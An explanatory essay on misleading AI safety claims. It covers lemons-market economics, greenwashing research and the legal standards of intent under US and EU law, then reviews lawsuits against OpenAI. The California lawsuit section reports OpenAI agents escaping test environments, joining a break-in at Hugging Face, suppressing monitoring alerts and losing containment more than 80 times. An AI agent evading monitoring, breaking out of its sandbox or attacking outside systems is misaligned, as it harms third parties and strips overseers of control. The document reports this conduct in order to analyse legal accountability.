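Misleading claims can also make safety less profitable. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained how a market can drive out good products when buyers can't recognise them. In his main example, sellers of used cars know whether their cars are reliable but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality and is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, and the price falls further.

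In Akerlof's extreme version, no one sells a car. Quality varies evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so no one trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

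Suppose buyers value a carefully made AI product at 100 and a careless one at 40. They can't tell them apart and expect an even mix, so they will pay 70. A careful company that spends 80 per product loses 10 on each sale, so it leaves the market or stops being careful. A careless company that spends 30 makes 40. Once no careful products are left, the price falls to 40, and buyers who would have paid 90 for a careful product that costs 80 to make can no longer find one.

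This can happen without anyone lying. The careless companies may sincerely believe that they are careful, but the result would be the same because it depends only on whether buyers can tell the products apart. If every company says that safety comes first, buyers can't use that claim to identify the careful ones. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, found that adding honest sellers to a model of this kind makes trade more likely only if the model also has a "traceability" condition that prevents arbitrage.

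Careful companies can survive if there are enough of them. With these numbers, buyers will pay at least 80 if two-thirds of products come from careful companies. But each careful company's effort raises the price every company can charge, including careless ones, so each is tempted to leave that effort to the others.

The real market for AI differs from this example. There are few leading developers, and buyers know their names. Buyers also care about price and capability. Some may barely care about safety, in which case accurate information about it would do little to help careful companies. Akerlof pointed out that markets develop remedies, including brand names, guarantees and professional licences. A brand name lets disappointed customers punish a company by not buying from it again.

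A guarantee works because it costs a careless company more than a careful one. If a company promises to pay 400 whenever its product fails, the promise costs 4 per sale if the product fails once in 100 sales, and 80 if it fails once in five. But a guarantee doesn't help much with catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

### Do misleading claims change what people trust and buy?

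Most evidence on how audiences respond comes from food and environmental claims rather than AI. In an American survey by the food marketing firm C.O.nxt, claims about animal welfare or "natural" production on meat, dairy and egg packaging made over half of consumers more inclined to buy. Chevron's advertisements are evidence that environmental claims can also change people's opinions of a company.

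Other studies look at people who suspect greenwashing. An experiment with 125 Spanish managers found that greenwashing negatively influenced business decisions, especially among managers who disliked risk or cared a lot about corporate reputation. These managers presumably resemble the people who buy AI systems for large companies more than supermarket shoppers do.

Suspicion doesn't always have this effect. In a survey of 693 tourists who had visited the Canary Islands, believing that hotels greenwash had no direct effect on trust in green claims or intention to choose green accommodation. Tourists who trusted green claims were more likely to intend to choose sustainably, though a survey can't easily show which caused which. Other research has found that people who perceive greenwashing trust green claims less and are less willing to buy. The effect may depend on how much the buyer has at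 stake.

A more serious limitation of these studies is that they survey people who perceive greenwashing, which leaves out the cases where people don't suspect a claim and it does most of its damage. It would be more useful to test whether people notice when a claim goes beyond its evidence. *Navigating Climate Change in Green Marketing* examines whether consumers can understand claims that a product is carbon neutral and adjust their suspicions accordingly, and criticizes academic work on greenwashing as mostly theoretical. Researchers could run a similar experiment by showing people an AI company's announcement, with or without the number of tests behind it, and asking how far they would trust the model.

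### Reputation can punish false claims

Incentives can also favour honesty. Research by Pascual Berrone, reported in strategy+business' *Getting Beyond Greenwashing*, indicates that greenwashing damages companies' reputations and market value. He shows executives how large the losses are to discourage them from greenwashing. Companies also face lawsuits, and Honda settled one over statements about a hybrid car's fuel efficiency. A study of companies around the world, summarised in Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), found that scrutiny from campaigners and others affects the extent to which companies disclose only their less important environmental impacts.

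A company that boasts about its conduct gives critics a reason to examine it. The supermarket chain Safeway had presented itself as a good environmentalist, and campaigners against salmon farming used this to embarrass it with a large advertisement in the *New York Times* that showed dead seals under a headline mocking Safeway's slogan. Activists gave BP a greenwashing award in 2002 for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, while Exxon, which had loudly questioned climate change, attracted less attention.

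The comparison between BP and Exxon suggests that punishing misleading claims can discourage disclosure. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a higher expected penalty always reduces greenwashing, but some companies respond by disclosing nothing. For example, a company's activities might succeed 90% of the time, with the other numbers as before. If the penalty is high enough to deter the company from hiding only its failure, investors value it at about 155 if it says nothing and 100 if it reports one success and one failure. It therefore says nothing, and the public learns less than before. In general, when η is at least 1, a company with a mixed record discloses everything if *r* is below 1/(2 − θ) and nothing if *r* is above it.

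Critics of AI developers might therefore get more information by targeting those that people expect to have problems and that know a lot about their own models. Harsh criticism of a company that has a good reputation but has done little testing could persuade it to stop publishing results. Laws that require disclosure would change this, because developers could no longer stay silent.

Damage to reputation is also a weak punishment for some claims. It works best when customers soon find out that a claim was false, as they would with a chatbot that constantly makes things up. They may never find out that a developer underestimated a small risk of catastrophe. Very profitable companies can also survive a scandal more easily, and optimistic managers underestimate the chance of one. Delmas and Burbano thought that exposure would deter companies much more if it had legal consequences, which it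 rarely did in the United States when they were writing. The Federal Trade Commission had brought 37 cases over environmental claims in the 1990s, then none until 2009, when it brought five.

### Can a self-interested promise do some good?

Scholl wrote that greenwashing often has real environmental benefits, and guessed that even hotel signs about reusing towels are mildly good for the environment. Similarly, if a developer hires ten safety researchers for publicity, they may still discover something useful, but hiring them can also mislead people about the company's priorities.

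*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) argues that gaps between a company's words and actions aren't necessarily bad, because talk about social responsibility can prompt improvements even when the company doesn't fully live up to it. If a developer publicly promises to test every model before release, an engineer who wants more time for testing can quote the promise to her boss. *Tweet this*, Emerald Publishing's promotional page about a study by Lisa Koep, quotes an executive who called such statements a "commitment device".

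Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, are more cautious about whether the talk will lead to action. They use the philosopher John Austin's distinction between what a speaker does by making a statement and how the statement affects listeners. A company makes a promise as soon as it announces one, but whether anything follows depends on how employees, customers and others respond, possibly years later, which the speaker can't control. They also set aside whether the spokesperson is sincere, because sincerity is hard to establish and, in their view, doesn't determine whether the statement succeeds. An insincere promise could therefore improve a company's conduct if other people took it seriously.

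Ambitious talk can also alienate employees. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, a study of an award-winning cosmetics company, found that high ambitions raised employees' moral expectations, and that failing to meet them could make the company seem hypocritical. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) argues that employees eventually disengage if managers keep repeating rhetoric that contradicts what the company does. At an AI developer, the staff who believed most strongly in the safety promises might be the first to leave, which would leave fewer people to insist that the company keep those promises.

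This argument also covers only statements about the future, such as "we will test every model," which can become true because someone made them. Saying "we tested this model" doesn't change whether the test happened. A developer that describes a planned safeguard as finished gives people false information about their current protection, even if it later builds the safeguard.

### What does intent add to the harm?

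Even if incentives can produce misleading claims without anyone intending to deceive, intent can still affect how much harm those claims do. An honest company will usually correct a false claim once someone points it out, while a deceptive one has a reason to keep the claim going, hide the evidence against it and discredit the person who found the mistake. A false claim that harms ten users a day would harm 300 if the company corrected it after a month, and 3,650 if the company concealed the problem for a year.

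Deceivers can also choose which false claims to make. They will prefer claims that are hard to check and important to the audience, and if critics start testing one kind of claim, they can move to another. Honest mistakes are scattered across many subjects, and outsiders will find some of them quickly.

But incentives can also make honest mistakes persist. If a company corrects each mistake but keeps the same bonuses and poor communication, it will make a new mistake in its own favor at every launch. Hundreds of sincere exaggerations across an industry could easily do more harm than one company's lie.

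A sincere believer can also be harder to correct than a liar. The manager in Lyon and Maxwell's model knows about the failure and hides it because this pays, so a larger penalty will change his behaviour. A team that has talked itself into believing its model is safe won't worry about exposure, because it thinks it has nothing to hide. A penalty may still help by giving the company's managers a reason to check the team's work, but critics also need to show the team convincing evidence that it is wrong.

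### Can a company that knows its incentives plead innocence?

An AI company's managers know that good safety news helps them sell products and recruit staff. They may also know that teams rarely report disappointing results. If they set up the system that produced a false claim, it is hard to excuse them on the grounds that nobody lied.

Companies may even benefit from knowing less. An environmental management system is a set of procedures that a company uses, among other things, to learn how its activities affect the environment. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the manager has no incentive to adopt one, because investors who know he has good information take his silence as a sign of bad news, and he can no longer pass off a hidden failure as ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Delmas, which found that many American firms rejected a standard system of this kind because they wanted to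 limit public access to internal information. Real systems have other benefits, such as helping a company obey the law, so the model doesn't imply that every company will prefer ignorance.

An AI developer could similarly avoid a test that might show its model is dangerous, and then truthfully say it has no evidence of danger. The press officer who writes this may be sincere. But if a manager skipped the test because she was afraid of the result, the company's ignorance was deliberate and is no defence.

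Still, the fact that incentives distort claims in general doesn't show that a particular claim is false. Every company gains from good publicity. If that incentive were enough to make a company guilty, no company could make an innocent mistake. The same would be true of the campaigners and competitors who criticise it, since they have incentives too.

It is more reasonable to ask what the company did about its incentives. Delmas and Burbano recommend putting fewer people in charge of decisions about environmental publicity, requiring staff to share performance data with the public relations department, and reminding managers that they tend to be too optimistic. An AI developer could similarly require every team to log each safety test before running it and have someone outside the launch team check the announcement against the log. These measures are cheap compared with training a frontier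 model. A developer that takes them and still publishes a false claim has a good case that its mistake was honest. A large developer that still hasn't taken them after several similar mistakes is at least negligent, and its managers are reckless if they suspected that the next announcement would be wrong too.

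## What must be proved about intent before a misleading safety claim is unlawful?

An American or European regulator can usually stop a company from making a misleading claim without proving that anyone meant to mislead. What people at the company knew matters more when a customer or investor sues for fraud, or when a court decides how much the company should pay. A developer that makes a misleading claim through negligence may therefore have broken the law, and under some rules it has broken the law even if it was careful.

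### What each rule requires

Take the developer that announced "our tests found no dangerous capability" although its model had broken into a simulated network. If the developer lied, knowing about the break-in, it could be liable under all the rules below. If it was reckless, making the claim despite serious doubts, it could almost always be liable too. The rules differ more when the developer was negligent and trusted a summary without checking it, or when it was careful but its reasonable checks missed the error.

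| Rule | What the other side must prove about the speaker's state of mind | Negligent speaker liable? | Careful speaker liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act: order to stop | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission Act: refunds for customers | A reasonable person would have known that the practice was dishonest or fraudulent | Possibly | No |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
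| California's False Advertising Law | The speaker knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the claim was untrue or misleading | Yes | No |
| Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Nothing for an order to stop; "knew or should have known" for a civil penalty | Yes | Order to stop only |
| Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Nothing for most false claims; knowledge for a failure to disclose | Yes, for most false claims | Yes, for most false claims |
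| Fraudulent misrepresentation | The speaker knew that the claim was false, or that she lacked the confidence or evidence she implied | No | No |
| US securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Intent to deceive or, in the lower courts, recklessness | No | No |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith | Yes | No |

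"Yes" means only that honesty is no defence. The other side must still prove the rest of its case, for instance that the claim mattered to the people who heard it.

### Rules that ignore intent

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices, doesn't have to show that a company knew its claim was misleading. Under the Commission's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, which roughly means likely to affect what they buy or do. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as teenagers, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

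Knowledge becomes relevant when the Commission seeks money. To win refunds for customers, it generally has to show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. Courts have also usually required some knowledge before making an executive pay personally, although reckless indifference to the truth is enough.

A company can break the law by making a claim without good evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true. Under the Commission's 1984 policy on substantiation, an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before publishing it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on, among other things, how much harm a false claim could do, what better evidence would cost and what experts in the field would expect. If the advertiser says tests prove the claim, it must have those tests. A developer that advertised its model as safe based only on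 a guess would violate this policy even if the guess was correct.

The Commission took this approach in 2025 with Workado, a company that had advertised its AI tool as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. The Commission alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on ordinary writing, barely better than a coin toss. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence, so the Commission never had to determine whether anyone at the company believed the 98% figure.

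California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. California courts have held that to prove a practice is "fraudulent," the state only has to show that members of the public are likely to be deceived. It does not have to show that the company intended to deceive them or that anyone relied on the claim. California's False Advertising Law does require some fault, but carelessness is enough.

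These laws cover more than advertisements. In the 1990s Nike responded to criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and university presidents. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, alleging that the statements were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate, where the US Constitution gives speakers more protection for honest mistakes. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled four to three that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own business to people who might buy its shoes. The case settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. A developer's blog post about how it tests its models looks a lot like Nike's letters. An executive's statements to a legislature are probably better protected, because the Constitution also protects the right to petition the government.

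The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers claims to consumers. Even a factually correct claim can violate it if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a decision to buy. National courts must be able to ban a misleading practice without proof of intent or negligence. Authorities can also require the company to supply evidence for its factual claims.

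In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a claim is misleading, a court doesn't also have to ask whether the company was diligent. The case concerned an Austrian company, Team4 Travel, whose ski holiday brochure said that certain hotels were available only through it. The hotels had promised this in their contracts, and the company had checked that they hadn't taken bookings from other operators, but some hotels then broke their promise. A careful developer would presumably be in the same position if it told consumers that a safeguard was always on and a contractor had secretly turned it off.

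This seems harsh on Team4 Travel, but less so if the company is only ordered to withdraw the brochure, because customers will be misled for as long as it circulates, however honest the company was. A large fine would be much harder to justify.

### Fraud and the mind of the speaker

A customer who sues for fraudulent misrepresentation has to prove a good deal more. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American common law that many courts follow, calls a misrepresentation fraudulent if the speaker:

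- knows or believes that it is false;
- is less confident of it than she states or implies; or
- knows that she doesn't have the basis for it that she states or implies.

Suppose an executive announces that "months of testing show our model is safe", knowing that the testing took an afternoon. She may have committed fraud even if she believes the model is safe, because she has lied about her evidence. If she believes her colleagues tested it for months, she hasn't committed fraud, even if she was careless not to ask them. A customer suing for fraud must also prove that he relied on the announcement and suffered a loss as a result.

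Investors face similar difficulties under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that negligence isn't enough for such a suit, though lower courts accept recklessness. Since 1995, investors' complaints have also had to state facts that support a strong inference of intent or recklessness. In *Tellabs* (2007) the Supreme Court explained that this inference has to be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors usually have to meet this standard before they can demand the company's internal documents, where the best evidence would be.

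Courts also disagree about whose knowledge counts as the company's. One federal appeals court looks at the people who made or approved the statement, and won't add together what different employees knew. On this view, a press officer's sincere announcement isn't fraudulent merely because two researchers had evidence against it. When the *Tellabs* case went back to another appeals court, Judge Richard Posner gave an example in which nobody would need to identify the guilty person. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, someone senior must have known this was false. A developer that claimed to test every model for dangerous capabilities, but had tested none, would be much closer to this example than one that got a single row wrong among a thousand test results.

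Many safety claims are opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, a developer could mislead investors by saying it believes its model is safe without mentioning that its own testers disagreed.

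*Omnicare* was about the documents a company files before it sells shares to the public, where the law is stricter. The company is liable for a material misstatement in them even if it made every reasonable check, while its directors can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly. An AI developer that repeats its safety claims in these documents can therefore be liable for a material misstatement it honestly believed.

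### The defence that a boast is not a fact

A developer can also argue that it never made a factual claim. American lawyers call vague boasting "puffery", and the Federal Trade Commission generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The EU directive similarly allows advertising statements that aren't meant to be taken literally.

In 2000 an American appeals court ruled on Pizza Hut's lawsuit against its competitor Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The judges thought the slogan by itself was only an opinion. It became misleading when Papa John's used it with advertisements that compared the two companies' sauce and dough, because these gave "better" a factual meaning. Papa John's still won, since Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

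Companies have used the same defence for statements about risk. JPMorgan Chase had called its risk management "highly disciplined", and some of its investors sued after the bank was caught up in the collapse of the energy company Enron. An appeals court ruled in 2009 that such statements were too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. If courts treat safety claims the same way, OpenAI's promise to "put teen safety first" may well be puffery. But its statement that "Parents can set Quiet Hours" is a factual claim, which OpenAI would have to prove if challenged.

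There is a good argument against treating safety claims like pizza slogans. A parent can't check a chatbot's safety as easily as a customer can taste a pizza, so a general assurance may affect the parent's decision more. An investor who reads that a bank is "highly disciplined" also probably knows that every bank says so, whereas a parent may never have read another developer's announcement.

The puffery defence also gives developers an incentive to be vague. A developer that publishes a safeguard's failure rate takes a legal risk that it could avoid by calling the safeguard "industry-leading" instead.

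### Pieces Technologies and a stated error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, took that risk. It sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning the system would very rarely invent something serious.

Texas's attorney general investigated and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to confirm them. It also agreed to tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knew or should have known about. It paid no penalty, denied breaking the law, and maintained that its figures were accurate.

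To support a serious error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors. Anyone can ask how many summaries it checked without knowing whether it believed its figure.

The settlement shows how a state can deal with a doubtful claim without accusing anyone of lying. But it is weak evidence about Pieces itself, because no court decided whether the figure was false, and small companies often settle because lawsuits are expensive.

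### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets rules for publishing safety frameworks and also bans two kinds of misleading statements. A developer of frontier models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or followed its own framework.

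Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made "in good faith" and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". The liar fails the first condition. The negligent speaker meets the first but fails the second, because it wasn't reasonable to announce the result without checking the summary. Only the careful speaker meets both and is protected. So although the exception mentions good faith, it leaves developers liable for negligence.

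The law leaves out many safety claims because of how it defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers only the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in certain ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A false claim about how well a developer contains its most dangerous models might therefore count, but a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers normally wouldn't, even if the chatbot harmed hundreds of them in separate incidents.

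Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that made a false statement about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this fine.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers only from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The amendments replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53, so New York's test is probably now also good faith and reasonableness. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act is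 due to take effect in January 2027.

Moving from "knowingly" to a reasonableness test greatly changes what the state must prove. Under the original bill, New York would have needed emails or witnesses to show what somebody at the company knew. Under a test like California's, it can win by showing that the company didn't do the checks a reasonable developer would have done. The ban is therefore easier to break, though the fines are smaller.

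### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI released the model without them. Fortune reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply.

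OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model had high cyber ability and could also work on its own for long periods, and that it didn't think this model could work on its own for that long. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine or ruling appears to have followed.

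The good-faith exception in SB 53 might not help OpenAI much here. It covers statements, but the Midas Project's main charge is that OpenAI failed to follow its framework, which is a separate violation. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI could have broken the law by releasing the model without them, even if its statement that it had complied was exempt as a reasonable mistake. If the framework was truly ambiguous, a court might find no violation, so a company can benefit from writing its own framework unclearly.

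### Florida's lawsuit

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) challenges statements about safety and ability. The most specific safety claim is a line from OpenAI's LinkedIn page, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The complaint also objects to OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission", its description of GPT-5 as a team of experts with PhDs, and advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm but do not warn that it makes mistakes.

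OpenAI could argue that "core to our mission" is puffery. This defence is weaker for the claim about teenagers, because "by default" suggests that specific protections are switched on. OpenAI could also point out that ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. But a notice in the product can correct an impression people got from an advertisement only if they see it before they rely on the product.

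Florida alleges that OpenAI knew about the dangers. Its evidence includes:

- OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" if someone gave it unsafe input;
- the release of GPT-4o in 2024, which OpenAI allegedly moved to the day before a launch by Google, leaving one week for safety tests that should have taken months;
- reports that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time;
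- OpenAI's later admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The GPT-4 report shows that OpenAI knew its model could do harm, but OpenAI published the report, so it isn't good evidence of concealment. Few parents read technical reports, however, and a company can disclose a danger to experts while reassuring everyone else. The allegations about GPT-4o matter more for intent. If executives told the public that the tests were thorough while knowing they were rushed, that would be close to fraud. But the marketing that Florida quotes is mostly about teenagers and what ChatGPT can do, with little about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Much of the evidence also comes from magazine articles and former employees, and no court has tested it.

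The lawsuit has ten counts, and they differ in what Florida has to prove.

| Count | Does Florida have to prove knowledge? |
|---|---|
| Deceptive practices | Not for an order to stop. For a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, OpenAI must have known or should have known that its conduct was deceptive |
| Unfair practices; unconscionable practices (two counts) | The same |
| Collecting data from children under 13 | Yes, unless the service is directed to children: OpenAI must actually have known that it was collecting a child's data |
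| Negligence | No |
| Gross negligence | Largely: OpenAI must have consciously disregarded the danger |
| Defective design | No |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI must have known of the danger or been able to discover it |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation (against OpenAI only) | Yes |
| Public nuisance | Generally not, though Florida pleads that OpenAI knew or should have known |

The Florida Attorney General cites a test for deceptive practices that is almost word for word the Federal Trade Commission's. Even the civil penalty for a "willful" violation doesn't require deliberate wrongdoing, because Florida law defines "willful" to include violations a company should have known it was committing.

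The fraud count looks weaker than the deceptive practices claim. Florida pleads that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT isn't safe for teenagers. "Should have known" describes negligence, but Florida's Supreme Court has listed knowing that the statement is false as an element of fraud. If Florida can prove only that OpenAI should have known, it could win on deceptive practices and still lose on fraud.

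Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the suit. In October, the company responded to the states' lawsuits collectively by pointing to ChatGPT's protections for children. The Florida Attorney General has also announced a criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. Prosecutors in a criminal case would have to meet a higher standard of proof than the state does in its civil suit.

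### Texas's lawsuit

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October 2026 under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the same law behind the Pieces settlement. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as reliable and safe while releasing an "undertrained" product without adequate guardrails. It accuses the company of putting market dominance ahead of users' safety. The alleged harms resemble those in Florida's complaint, including the "public humiliation" of professionals who trusted ChatGPT's answers.

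Most of the Texas act's prohibitions on false claims don't require proof that the company knew the claim was false. A failure to disclose is unlawful only if the company knew the information at the time and withheld it to get customers to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. So if Texas proves that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and that this was misleading, it doesn't need to prove what anyone at OpenAI knew or intended, but it may have to if it relies on warnings that OpenAI never gave.

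OpenAI responded that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and build more safeguards. Fox 7 Austin lists some of these safeguards, including a system that estimates users' ages and gives likely minors more protection. OpenAI added that it wanted "pragmatic AI policies that apply to the entire AI industry - not just one company". Later safeguards could persuade a court that no injunction is necessary, but they don't show that earlier claims were accurate. They might suggest that those claims were inaccurate, although companies also improve products that are already safe.

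### California's lawsuit

California's lawsuit is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models. The lawsuit followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in over about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned what was happening from Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, challenges OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments that they couldn't break out of. The state alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged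 Safety Failures* explains that these are incidents the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or profits from the alleged misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

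California often uses the word "knowingly", but mostly about OpenAI's testing. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product" without proper oversight and misled the public about it. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowing that its models were dangerous, but he doesn't clearly accuse anyone of knowing that the company's assurances about containment were false when it gave them. A company could know that a model was dangerous but sincerely and mistakenly believe that the model was contained.

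In other parts of the complaint, California goes further and alleges that OpenAI had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate but continued anyway. That is at least reckless if the people who made the assurances saw the evidence. But the complaint's phrase "ignored or missed", used about the signs of the agents' escape, also covers mere negligence. California doesn't have to choose between recklessness and negligence under the Unfair Competition Law, because it can win by showing that the assurances were likely to deceive people.

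Some of California's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The state notes that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to the Associated Press, the state also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both reports came out after July, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI knew when it gave its earlier assurances. The older warnings are better evidence that an attack was foreseeable.

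In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" and describes plans for more isolated test environments. Its reply that every major lab has identified the same problem could support an argument that it took reasonable care by industry standards. It is a weak defence to the charge that its assurances were misleading, since customers may have believed them because they didn't know the whole industry had this problem.

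The main claim uses the Unfair Competition Law, although SB 53 deals specifically with false statements about catastrophic risk. The older law has advantages for the state because it covers claims about any kind of risk, has no good-faith exception, and lets the state seek the return of money. Its penalties per violation are far smaller, but courts can count a great many violations. When IBTimes UK reported on the suit, no court had ruled on either claim.

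### Why allege knowledge without having to prove it?

Knowledge can raise the penalty even where it isn't needed for liability. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a judge who sets a penalty must consider how willful the misconduct was. In Texas, whoever sets the penalty must consider whether the company knew its conduct was illegal. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. That was $1,250 for each of 241,630 violations, or half the maximum. A state that could show only an honest mistake would have trouble winning a penalty that large.

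States also combine claims that require knowledge with claims that don't. Florida must prove knowledge for its fraud claim, and it has reserved the right to seek punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and which Florida law allows only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Knowledge may matter for California's nuisance claim too. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order that made three companies pay to clean up lead paint in homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's case is about testing a product rather than promoting one, so a court might apply a different standard, but it is safer for the state to allege knowledge, even if it turns out not to need to prove it.

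Allegations about knowledge also help a state sue executives. Florida claims that Altman personally took part in the deception and approved it. A court is unlikely to hold a chief executive liable for every misleading sentence on the company's website, but it might hold him liable for one that he knew was misleading and didn't correct.

Attorneys general are also elected in all three of these states, and "OpenAI knew" makes a better headline than "OpenAI's statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer". Alleging knowledge may also help persuade a jury, since people tend to see harm as more intentional when they disapprove of it. A state would therefore have reasons to allege knowledge even if its evidence were weak, though this doesn't mean that the allegations are false.

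If a developer's published warnings can be used as evidence that it knew about a danger, its lawyers may advise it to publish fewer of them, unless a law like SB 53 requires disclosure. Courts could help by distinguishing a company that discloses a danger and acts on it from one that discloses it and then tells customers not to worry.

An attorney general who alleges that a company knew its safety claims were misleading may never have to prove that knowledge. If California wins because OpenAI's assurances were likely to deceive the public, the judgment will establish that the assurances were misleading, but it may not settle whether anyone at OpenAI knew that at the time.

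## How can a safety claim be checked without knowing why it was made?

Readers, like courts, can judge whether a safety claim is misleading by comparing what it leads people to believe with the evidence behind it. Getting the evidence is usually the hard part, because the developer holds most of it.

### Five questions to ask

1. What exactly does the claim say? Copy the words, the date and the name of the model, since developers revise both their web pages and their models.
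2. What will a reasonable reader believe after seeing it? This may go well beyond the words.
3. What evidence would that belief need? It helps to answer this before looking at what the developer published, because almost any table of results looks impressive to someone who hasn't decided what to look for.
4. What evidence has the developer published?
5. What result would show that the claim is false? If no result could, it is a slogan rather than a factual claim.

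If the published evidence falls short of what the belief needs, the claim is unsupported. It may still be true.

### "Strongest safeguards yet"

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 uses the phrase "strongest safeguards yet". This only compares the safeguards with those on OpenAI's earlier models, but many readers will also believe that the new ones are strong enough.

To support the comparison between its old and new safeguards, OpenAI would have to try the same attacks on both and report how often each set of safeguards failed. The claim would be false if more attacks got past the new ones. To support the belief that the new safeguards are strong enough, OpenAI would also have to report how hard the attackers tried and how much damage they could do with this model if they succeeded.

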